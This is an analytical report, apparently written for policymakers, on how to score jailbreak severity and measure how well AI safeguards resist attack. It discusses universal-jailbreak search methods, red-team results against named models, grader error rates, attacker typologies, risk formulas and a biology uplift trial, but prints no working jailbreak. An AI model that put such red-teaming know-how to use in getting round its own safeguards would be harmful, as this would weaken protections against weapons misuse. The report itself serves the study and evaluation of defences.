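The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. A large capability gain keeps the rating from falling too low, and a small one limits how high it can go. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a small gain can still get a high total from the other axes. The Forum's rule should prevent a famous but nearly useless jailbreak from causing alarm, but it could also underrate one that gives modest help to a very large number of people.

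An attacker who jailbreaks a model to flood a website with traffic, for example, would get a low gain score, because criminals already sell this service cheaply. The score would be higher if the model could mount a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum stresses that even a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless. Developers should still deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

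The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, although Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the company had helped to write it.

### A baseline that moves

Both scales measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond what is already available at the time. As other models improve, a jailbreak that would once have been rated serious can drop to a score of zero, even if no one has made the jailbroken model safer.

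Log4Shell's score falls because defenders learned about the flaw and can now detect it, so an attacker who finds it again has little to exploit. The score would fall just as far if a rival company released a model that could find unknown flaws of the same kind, but defenders would be no safer and attackers would have two tools instead of one. Neither scale appears to distinguish between these cases. If an approval depended on the score, each new release by a careless competitor would loosen the condition on everyone else, even though no official had decided to accept more risk.

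An authority could avoid this by recording, when it approves a model, which other models count towards the baseline. It could still lower a score once defenders had dealt with a flaw, but not because a later model had poor safeguards. The drawback is that a company could lose its approval over help that had since become easy to get elsewhere.

Another option is to leave the baseline out altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique by how widely and how well it works:

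score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of vendors whose models are affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and F the average quality of the answers. A technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95 out of 10. This score cannot fall just because another tool has become equally capable. But the formula doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are, so a technique that makes every chatbot write mild insults could outscore one that gets a single model to break into power stations. The score may be useful for comparing techniques, but it is a poor basis for withdrawing a model.

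### Who does the scoring

The developer is usually best placed to score a jailbreak because it can run the model without safeguards, check the traffic logs, and quickly repeat the technique on its other models. But it also benefits from a low score. Anthropic's rule that assessors may raise a level but not lower it offers some protection, but the rule applies only after someone has scored all four axes, and a developer that persuades itself that the capability gain is zero never scores the other three.

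Resilient Cyber compares this with software vendors rating their own flaws and argues that an independent body should own the scale. It favors a scoring project at OWASP, a software security non-profit. The author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, so he is not neutral, but the concern about self-assessment is sound. CAISI could score jailbreaks of approved models itself if developers gave it the access that Anthropic has promised, including to the safeguards.

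According to the same article, neither scale accounts for what the model is connected to, a gap that independent scoring would not fill. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is far less serious than the same jailbreak of a model that can act on a company's live systems. CVSS similarly rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is exposed, and US federal agencies recently replaced it as the basis for deciding which flaws to fix. An authority would therefore do better to treat a severity level as one piece of evidence than to let it trigger a withdrawal automatically.

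### Nothing yet for biology

Neither scale covers biological or chemical weapons, where a single failure could do the most harm. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* finds the same imbalance in how Anthropic receives reports. Researchers can easily report cyber jailbreaks through an open channel, while the programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is tightly restricted. The article attributes the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. There is also a reasonable case for secrecy in biology, because publishing a working jailbreak could do damage that no later fix would undo.

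Extending the cyber scale to biology would take more than new examples. In its draft, Anthropic asks whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices", which makes sense for hacking because beginners already have plenty of tools. But the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons mainly concerns novices. A jailbreak that guided a novice through making such a weapon might teach an expert nothing, so it could score low for capability gain on the cyber scale even though the biological safeguards exist to prevent it.

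## Which statistics show how well safeguards resist attack

A severity scale rates known jailbreaks, but an authority deciding whether to approve a model also needs to know how hard the next one will be to find. Testers measure that difficulty with several statistics, and the same safeguards can look strong on one and weak on another.

| Measure | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | How a model copes with a typical attack | Whether a persistent attacker gets through in the end |
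| Success within k attempts | How quickly protection wears away under repeated attack | Whether later attempts were better than earlier ones or only more numerous |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | How much work a skilled person needs to find a reusable method | How far the time depended on that person's skill, tools and luck |
| Dollars to find a universal jailbreak | Whether a cheap automated search is enough | Labour, the cost of building the tools, and attacks outside the search |
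| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | How often a large group of testers finds a serious weakness for a given amount of probing | How good the queries were, and how shaky a rate based on one or two findings is |

Success per attempt and success within k attempts usually count single harmful answers. The other measures count reusable attack methods, which matter more if an attacker needs dozens of answers.

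A model that refused every request would get a perfect result on all five statistics. *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of test questions about national security risks, is based on the idea that an ideal safeguard keeps dangerous knowledge from attackers without making the model less useful. Any resistance figure therefore needs the refusal rate for ordinary requests beside it. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's first classifier prototype, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

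### Hours of expert work

The best-known safeguard result in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in every other system it had tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

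With only one search of each system, some of the difference could be luck. If the two systems were equally strong and search times varied like the waiting times for random events, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one case in 41. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. A twofold difference would occur one time in three, so it would be very weak evidence that the second system was stronger.

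It is less clear what the hours measure. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public attack. If the seven-hour attack became public before the developer blocked it, someone might also jailbreak the second system in minutes, even though it had not changed. Davies, whose team did this work, called time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* and said his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. Seven hours of its work in 2026 therefore probably achieves more than seven hours did in 2025, so a series of such times may understate how much safeguards have improved.

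A single jailbreak time for a whole model can also mislead, because the time can vary by subject. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The UK AI Security Institute attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). An authority therefore cannot assume that a more capable successor will be at least as hard to break.

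### The price of an automated search

FAR.AI measures resistance in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and had software combine them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. They tried each jailbreak on a few questions, then tried the ones that did well on more questions. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 questions in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

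| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated to exceed $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated to exceed $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical estimate of the minimum cost of a successful search for a universal jailbreak. When 1,000 random jailbreaks all fail, up to about three in every 1,000 of the same kind could still be universal, at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues calculate what it would cost to find one if universal jailbreaks were that common. A longer search that also failed would raise the estimate, even if the model stayed the same. They give the same figure, $14,200, wherever random search found nothing, including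 for Grok 4.5 on biology, so it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The low prices also depend on how they are calculated. For cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, which is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Many of those jailbreaks were near-copies, so the full report also estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one and confirm that it works reliably. The estimate is $206 if the attacker screens out weak candidates cheaply and $954 if the attacker tests every candidate in full. The models ranked the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, so the dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than as prices. They include the fees for using the model, but not labour or the cost of building FAR.AI's tools.

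Skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose without tailoring them to any particular model. Anyone who learned which combinations to use would need to try only one or two.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any area. But AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent that draws on OpenAI's documentation. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. An August article in AI Frontiers, which Gleave co-wrote, also mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyber attacks.

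The previous model, GPT-5.5, had a similar pair of results. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. FAR.AI later found no such jailbreak.

The two organisations may have tested different safeguards. AISI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, and OpenAI says it then reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the public version in mid-July. They also set different tasks. FAR.AI asked questions through a chat interface, while AISI had the model carry out multi-step work.

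The biggest difference is probably in the attacks. FAR.AI used fixed attacks, which the tester writes in advance and does not change in response to the model. Some included follow-up messages, but these were also scripted. An adaptive attacker studies each refusal and tries something better. Timm and colleagues left out automated adaptive methods because running them against every model and question would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. One of the methods they left out is AISI's automated technique, which mostly got past Anthropic's latest classifier in Anthropic's own tests.

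Six hours of work can be consistent with a price above $14,000. Six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour, but FAR.AI's estimate applies to somebody searching at random with its tools. An expert with a better method can spend much less.

The same problem appeared in older tests. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) objected that researchers mostly tested defences with single-turn attacks, although real users ask one question after another. FAR.AI's test is good for identifying weak safeguards, since a model that fails against low-effort fixed attacks clearly needs more work. It is much less informative about models that pass, which are the ones an authority would consider approving.

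### From one attempt to fifty

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to break AI models, has tested 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In December 2026 its newest results were:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
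| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A 1.4% chance sounds small, but over 50 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

At Gemini 4 Neon's chemical rate of 5.7%, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is about 95%. A fourfold difference between two models on the first attempt shrinks to less than twofold by the fiftieth and would almost disappear after several hundred.

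Results from Gray Swan's own competition suggest that some attempts are more likely to succeed than others, although the calculation assumes that all have the same chance. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance, someone who sent 1,260 would expect about 35 successes and would almost certainly get at least one. But only 1,179 people, about 26%, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but the concentration of successes also suggests that some people had found methods they could reuse.

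If ten of 100 attackers have a method that works 14% of the time and the other 90 have no chance, the average success rate is still 1.4% per attempt. After 50 attempts each, about ten attackers will have succeeded, rather than the 51 expected if all were equally skilled, but each of the ten will have about seven harmful answers. Assuming equal skill therefore overstates how many attackers succeed and understates how much each successful one obtains. The second error is more serious for a weapon that takes dozens of answers to make.

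The same applies to questions. A model could score 1.4% because it nearly always answers a few questions and never answers the rest. Repeating an attack on the other questions would then achieve nothing, while anyone who needed one of the answers it does give would get it at once.

Success rates also depend on what testers count as an attempt. In the competition, every message counts, so a conversation that succeeds on its tenth message has a success rate of 10%. Gray Swan's benchmarks include attacks that run over several turns, so their rates are not directly comparable with the competition's. Testers can avoid much of this problem by measuring success within k attempts directly, letting the same person pursue the same goal k times. Calculating it from the single-attempt rate again assumes that all attempts are alike.

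### When testers find nothing, or only one thing

The tests of Anthropic's final classifier system took about 1,700 hours and found no jailbreak that answered all eight target questions. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

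λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / 1,700 ≈ 1 / 567

The test therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate higher than one universal jailbreak per 567 hours. Ten people could work that many hours in a week and a half. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,700 hours of testing is too little to show that. To support a limit of one per 10,000 hours, testers would have to work for 30,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

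The same tests produced one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that answered at least six of the eight questions, in about 198,000 queries. The obvious estimate is one per 198,000. However, a single finding is compatible with a wide range of rates. The usual 95% interval for the number of findings to expect from that many queries runs from 0.025 to 5.57, so

- the highest compatible rate is 5.57 / 198,000, or about one in 35,500;
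- the lowest is 0.025 / 198,000, or about one in 7.8 million.

The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 220. Anthropic's older design, with separate input and output classifiers, had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, for an interval of about one in 31,000 to one in 100,000. Much of that interval is also compatible with the new system's result. If the two designs were equally strong, chance would favour the new one by this much about 15% of the time. The new system is probably better, but these counts do not establish that.

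The time an attack takes is also uncertain, because the 30 hours that Cunningham and colleagues report for the one successful attack are the tester's own estimate and exclude everyone who failed. All the testers together spent about 1,700 hours to produce that one finding. An attacker as good as the successful tester might need 30 hours, but one typical of the group should expect to need far longer.

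How safeguards rank can also depend on the measure. Testers found almost the same number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries in Anthropic's exchange classifier and its later two-stage cascade, but they took less time on average to find each one in the cascade. The cascade therefore looks weaker when measured by time per vulnerability.

Finally, the result depends on what counts as universal. For its headline claim, Anthropic counts an attack as universal only if it gets answers to all eight questions. A method that worked 90% of the time on each question would succeed on all eight at the first attempt only 43% of the time, although an attacker could retry the ones that failed. FAR.AI requires 75%, which is six out of eight. By that standard, Anthropic's single high-risk vulnerability would probably have counted as a universal jailbreak.

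### Attackers who learn, share or outclass the testers

All these calculations treat every attempt or hour as about equally likely to succeed, and real attackers as similar to the testers. If people learn as they work, their success rate rises. In Anthropic's week-long public challenge in February 2025, all four complete successes came in the last two days. If participants spread their roughly 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had worked about 2,640 hours without a complete success by the end of the fifth day. The formula would then have given an upper limit of one success per 880 hours. The actual rate over the next two days was about one per 265 hours, more than three times that limit.

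The sharing of jailbreaks is even harder to account for. A rate of one vulnerability per 198,000 queries measures only how hard it is to find a jailbreak. A safeguard could therefore have a very low discovery rate and still fail to stop thousands of people in the week after a jailbreak becomes public.

Attackers may also be more skilled than the testers. The outside experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade, for example, were more skilled than the bounty participants. Those participants made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, so the formula would put the rate at no more than one in 190,000. That limit may have been true for them, but more of their queries would have narrowed the interval without making it apply to the experts.

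Tests by experts may also understate how well safeguards resist novices who work alone. Bounty participants know which questions to ask, and Anthropic gave some of them sample marking schemes. Novices trying to make a weapon have neither advantage, and AISI expects them to take far longer than its own experts to develop a comparable attack. This does not apply to novices who can get a finished jailbreak from somebody else.

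### Errors in the grading

Testers usually have software decide which attacks worked, because nobody can read several million messages. FAR.AI used an AI model to score how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. Members of its red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. When checked against their final labels, the model had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

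False successes distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 attacks work. A grader with FAR.AI's error rates would detect about 76 of them and add about 2,300 false successes, so a true success rate of 0.1% would be measured as 2.4%. The 1.4% success rate that Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Astra is lower than FAR.AI's rate of false successes. Gray Swan's grader may well be more accurate, but the 1.4% is hard to interpret without knowing that grader's error rate.

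Missed successes can hide a universal jailbreak. In biology, FAR.AI's software missed a third of the real successes, so a jailbreak that worked on every question would score about 67% on average, below the 75% that FAR.AI requires. This may be part of the reason why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four flagship models, including the two that did badly elsewhere. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for explosives even though the software missed 27% of successes there, which would also put a perfect jailbreak just below the cut-off. The software must therefore miss more of the successes from some jailbreaks than from others.

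FAR.AI's error rates may be slightly too low. The team reconsidered its labels only where the software and the first human label disagreed. This could only raise the software's apparent accuracy, and it reduced the share of missed successes from 28.5% to 23.6%. The labellers were experts in red-teaming, not in biology or chemistry, and they judged whether an answer was specific enough to be useful without testing whether it was correct.

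Developers' results are harder to check because developers often grade jailbreaks against unpublished criteria. AI Frontiers notes that one company might treat a finding as extremely serious while another considers it minor. Readers can therefore learn little from a count of serious vulnerabilities unless the developer also publishes its criteria.

### How long a result lasts

A resistance figure describes one version of a system at one time. When SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's red-teamer had found for the old model remained. In the four other areas, the new model had about as many jailbreaks as the old one, or more. Using the old model's results to approve the new one would have been too strict about biology and might have been too lenient about the other areas.

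Changing the safeguards has the same effect, even if the model stays the same. After AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked because of a problem with OpenAI's configuration. The six-hour figure therefore applied to the earlier safeguards, and there was no equivalent figure for the final version.

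Fixed tests also lose value as developers learn what is in them, because a rising score might then show only that a developer had blocked the attacks in the test. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because companies quickly block the exact wording of well-known ones. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

A result can also become outdated even if the system doesn't change, because attackers find new techniques or share old ones. An authority would therefore need to set an expiry date for results as well as a list of changes that trigger a new test. Four months after FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan was reporting on GPT-6.2 Sol, so an annual test would miss several generations of models.

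### What a regulator should require

Expert hours in an adaptive attack are the most useful single measure for well-defended models, because they come closest to what a determined attacker would do. They need other figures alongside them, since a time from one team is hard to compare with anything else. At a minimum, a regulator should require the following for each hazard area and each type of access:

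- The date and the exact system under test, including the model version, classifiers, settings and type of account. Testers should confirm on the live service that the public gets the same system.
- The total hours that an independent expert team spent, including unsuccessful work, and the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The team should be free to adapt its attacks, use automated tools and start from any method it already knows. If it finds nothing, the developer should report the highest rate compatible with that result.
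- Success within one, ten and 100 attempts by the same attacker on the same goal, with the spread across attackers and questions as well as the average. Testers should measure this directly.
- Results on a fixed set of known attacks, broken down by type, so that officials can compare models and spot anything that got worse after an update. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* proposes publishing such a breakdown with every release, and a manual review when a model's results under two test regimes differ by more than 15 percentage points.
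- The raw numbers of testers, hours, queries and successes, with 95% intervals and the definition of a universal jailbreak.
- The grader's rates of false and missed successes in each hazard area. Subject experts should check a random sample of answers without seeing the software's verdicts.
- Results for the same questions from the model without safeguards, and from the guarded model when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. AISI has found that models sometimes answer malicious requests without any jailbreak, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, assesses ordinary safety as well as resistance to jailbreaks.
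- The share of ordinary requests that the system refuses at the same settings.

The regulator should also fix the length of the expert test in advance, so that a developer cannot end it at a convenient moment. The length depends on the claim the developer wants to make. To be 95% confident that this team would need more than 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the regulator would need 3,000 hours of work without finding one. AISI's record suggests that few tests would run that long. Its experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have reported on, and in the well-defended systems for which AISI gives a time, they took less than a working day.

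## How much residual risk is tolerable, and from which attackers

An authority cannot estimate how much harm a model's release would do just from knowing that experts took six hours to break its safeguards, or from knowing its residual bypass rate (the share of harmful attempts that succeed with every safeguard running). The harm also depends on how many people try, how long they keep trying, how much the model improves their chances, and what else they need, such as money, materials or a laboratory.

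Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000 people with little training set out each year to build a biological weapon. Without AI, 1% of them would succeed. An unguarded model would raise that to 1.4%, an uplift of 0.4 percentage points, so releasing it would lead to

1,000 × 0.004 = 4 extra successes a year

Now suppose that only 5% of these people can defeat the safeguards. They get the model's full help and everyone else gets none:

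1,000 × 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.2 extra successes a year

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, 5% of them bypass the model's safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. The result is one extra attack every five years. If only ten people a year tried, it would be one every 500 years. If 1,000 tried and the uplift were four percentage points, it would be two a year. The bypass rate is 5% in all three cases, so nobody can judge whether it is acceptable without also knowing the number of attackers and the uplift.

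The 5% here is a share of people, not of attempts, so it already allows for repeated tries.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate these numbers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind plans to justify its releases with safety cases. The company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rely on the model lacking a dangerous ability from cases that rely on measures to control it. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model has the ability, so their argument depends on the safeguards.

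Their imaginary developer has to show that releasing the guarded model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, T, which might be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. It does this in six steps:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask on the way to causing the harm.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each tester has had answered after a given amount of work, scoring every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's).
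3. The developer adds time for safeguards that would disrupt the test. Banning testers' accounts, for example, would keep interrupting their work. The developer instead tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time that a separate team needs to get round a ban.
4. Specialists estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without AI and with the unguarded model.
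5. The developer combines all this into an estimate of the harm that the guarded model adds.
6. It compares the estimate with T, before release and continuously afterwards.

The calculation in the fifth step starts from a formula for annual risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a success. The chance of success after working for time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who give up early and those who persist. The developer calculates R with the guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the harm the release adds.

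The red team's results determine p(t) for the guarded model. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, an unguarded model answers r requests in r/Q days. Evading the safeguards for all of them takes extra time, E(r), so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who persists has the same chance of success but needs more time. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and asks three questions a day. An unguarded model would provide them in 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes 40 more days, the novice needs 60 days in all. If only one novice in 20 is willing to continue that long, the safeguards would stop about 95% of them, roughly as in the example above. They would not stop someone prepared to spend a year.

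Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, although they think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, although more people might try if jailbreaking is easy. Another is that attempts are independent, which is false once attackers share jailbreaks. The researchers partly address this by letting the red team search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could. They also want testers who are more skilled than the average novice, earn large sums for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer.

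If the risk is forecast to exceed T after release, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. In the simulation, the risk took three months to exceed T, because even attackers with full access needed time to finish their projects. Both the month and the simulation's inputs are illustrative. The researchers say that a month would be far too long if a jailbreak allowed large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Some cyber attacks would probably be that fast.

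### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The safety case builds on a more general procedure that the UK government's testers published in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks a developer to:

- state what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and the assumptions;
- list the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers off the system, and those that keep the protection working over time;
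- collect evidence that they are sufficient, with third parties producing or checking some of it;
- plan regular reassessments;
- decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, and preferably let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

These steps make a developer's argument easier to inspect, but they do not set a tolerable level of risk. The institute's example requirement is that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. No current safeguard could meet this requirement if it is read literally, since the institute's experts have broken every system they have reported on. A developer would have to specify how often, for whom and for how long the safeguards may fail.

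According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, developers and officials could make transparent decisions about release if they tied thresholds on safeguard measurements to levels of risk. It presents the safety case as one way to do this, but not the only one.

### Which attackers developers claim to stop

Clymer and colleagues cover only novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. Other attackers differ in what they want from a model and in how far developers' standards apply to them:

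| Attacker | What a model could add | Do developers' standards claim to stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Curious person with no plan to cause harm | Forbidden answers, and perhaps a jailbreak to share | Mostly not, though the filters often block them |
| Novice with harmful intent | Instructions, troubleshooting and a plan | Yes, they are the main target |
| Skilled individual | Speed, and knowledge outside their own speciality | Only in part |
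| Organised group | The same, for several people with money and equipment | Yes if its members have only basic training, otherwise unclear |
| State | Faster work, or new weapons | Generally not through the standards for public release |

Curious people add to the residual risk because they may publish a jailbreak that a dangerous person then uses. Thousands of them probe a popular model, so they could find more jailbreaks than the attackers do.

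Anthropic's ASL-3 standards address different attackers for model theft and for misuse. In its rules on theft of the model's weights, Anthropic lists terrorist organisations and organised criminals among the groups it aims to resist. The misuse safeguards mainly target people with basic technical training, whom Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as having "relatively modest resources and expertise". This difference is easy to miss because Anthropic announced the whole package as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers".

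Anthropic has also considered state attackers. In March 2025 it added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. When it explained Claude Fable 5's broad block on biology, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Safeguards built for novices may also hinder a state's scientists, but developers have made no comparable public claim that they would.

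Standards for cyber attacks have a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that companies focus on low-skilled attackers and on models that can carry out attacks alone. Amazon's threshold also mentions a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. The frameworks generally set no threshold for help to advanced persistent threats, which are highly skilled, well-funded groups that often work for states. The Forum suggests these groups may gain less from a model at first, but acknowledges they may be able to do the most harm.

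Known misuse involves more than novices. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored propaganda groups, the radio station WDBO reported. Other users attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and included only activity it had disrupted, so they cannot be used to work out how many people attempt misuse. That number is among the most important in the risk calculation and among the hardest to estimate.

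### How 20 skilled attackers can outweigh 1,000 novices

Suppose 20 skilled people join the 1,000 novices in the invented example. These 20 already have laboratory experience and need help only with a few difficult steps, so an unguarded model raises each one's chance of success from 20% to 30%. Half of them can defeat the safeguards.

| | Novices | Skilled attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |
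| Uplift from the unguarded model | 0.4 points | 10 points | |
| Share who defeat the safeguards | 5% | 50% | |
| Extra successes a year without safeguards | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Extra successes a year with safeguards | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The skilled attackers are 2% of the people but account for 83% of the remaining harm. A developer that tested only against novices could truthfully report that its safeguards had removed 95% of the risk from novices, even though the total risk had fallen by only 80%. Further work on novices would achieve little, since reducing their bypass rate from 5% to 1% would lower the total only from 1.2 to 1.04, while halving the skilled attackers' rate would lower it to 0.7.

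The result depends heavily on the uplift for skilled people. If they already knew nearly everything the model could tell them, it might raise their chance of success by only half a percentage point, or 0.05 extra successes a year, and novices would again account for most of the extra successes. This is the usual reason for concentrating on novices. It is reasonable as long as models mostly repeat what experts know, but it becomes weaker as models begin to solve problems that experts find hard.

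Skilled people can also raise the risk from novices by publishing jailbreaks. If 60% of the novices obtained one, their extra successes would rise from 0.2 to 2.4 a year.

### What the largest laboratory trial found

The best public evidence on uplift for novices comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial measured what the models could add with no safety classifiers running.

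Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The main result was the share of people who completed all three of the tasks that formed the core of the process. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it, a difference well within chance.

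Other results suggest that the models helped a little. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

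Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals include no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, but they make a very large benefit from these models unlikely.

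A developer could put such a multiplier into the risk calculation, but would first need to know how many people succeed without AI. In the invented example, 10 of the 1,000 novices do. Multiplying by 1.32 adds about three successes a year, with an interval from three fewer to nearly 14 more. If only one in 1,000 novices succeeded without AI, these changes would be a tenth as large.

The main comparison also had less statistical power than the trial's size suggests. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. Actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference therefore falls well short of showing that the models had no effect.

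### What the trial cannot show about newer models

The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk". Some of the obstacles participants met may already have shrunk. In the cloning task, for example, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a better model might get these right. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people with more practice might do better.

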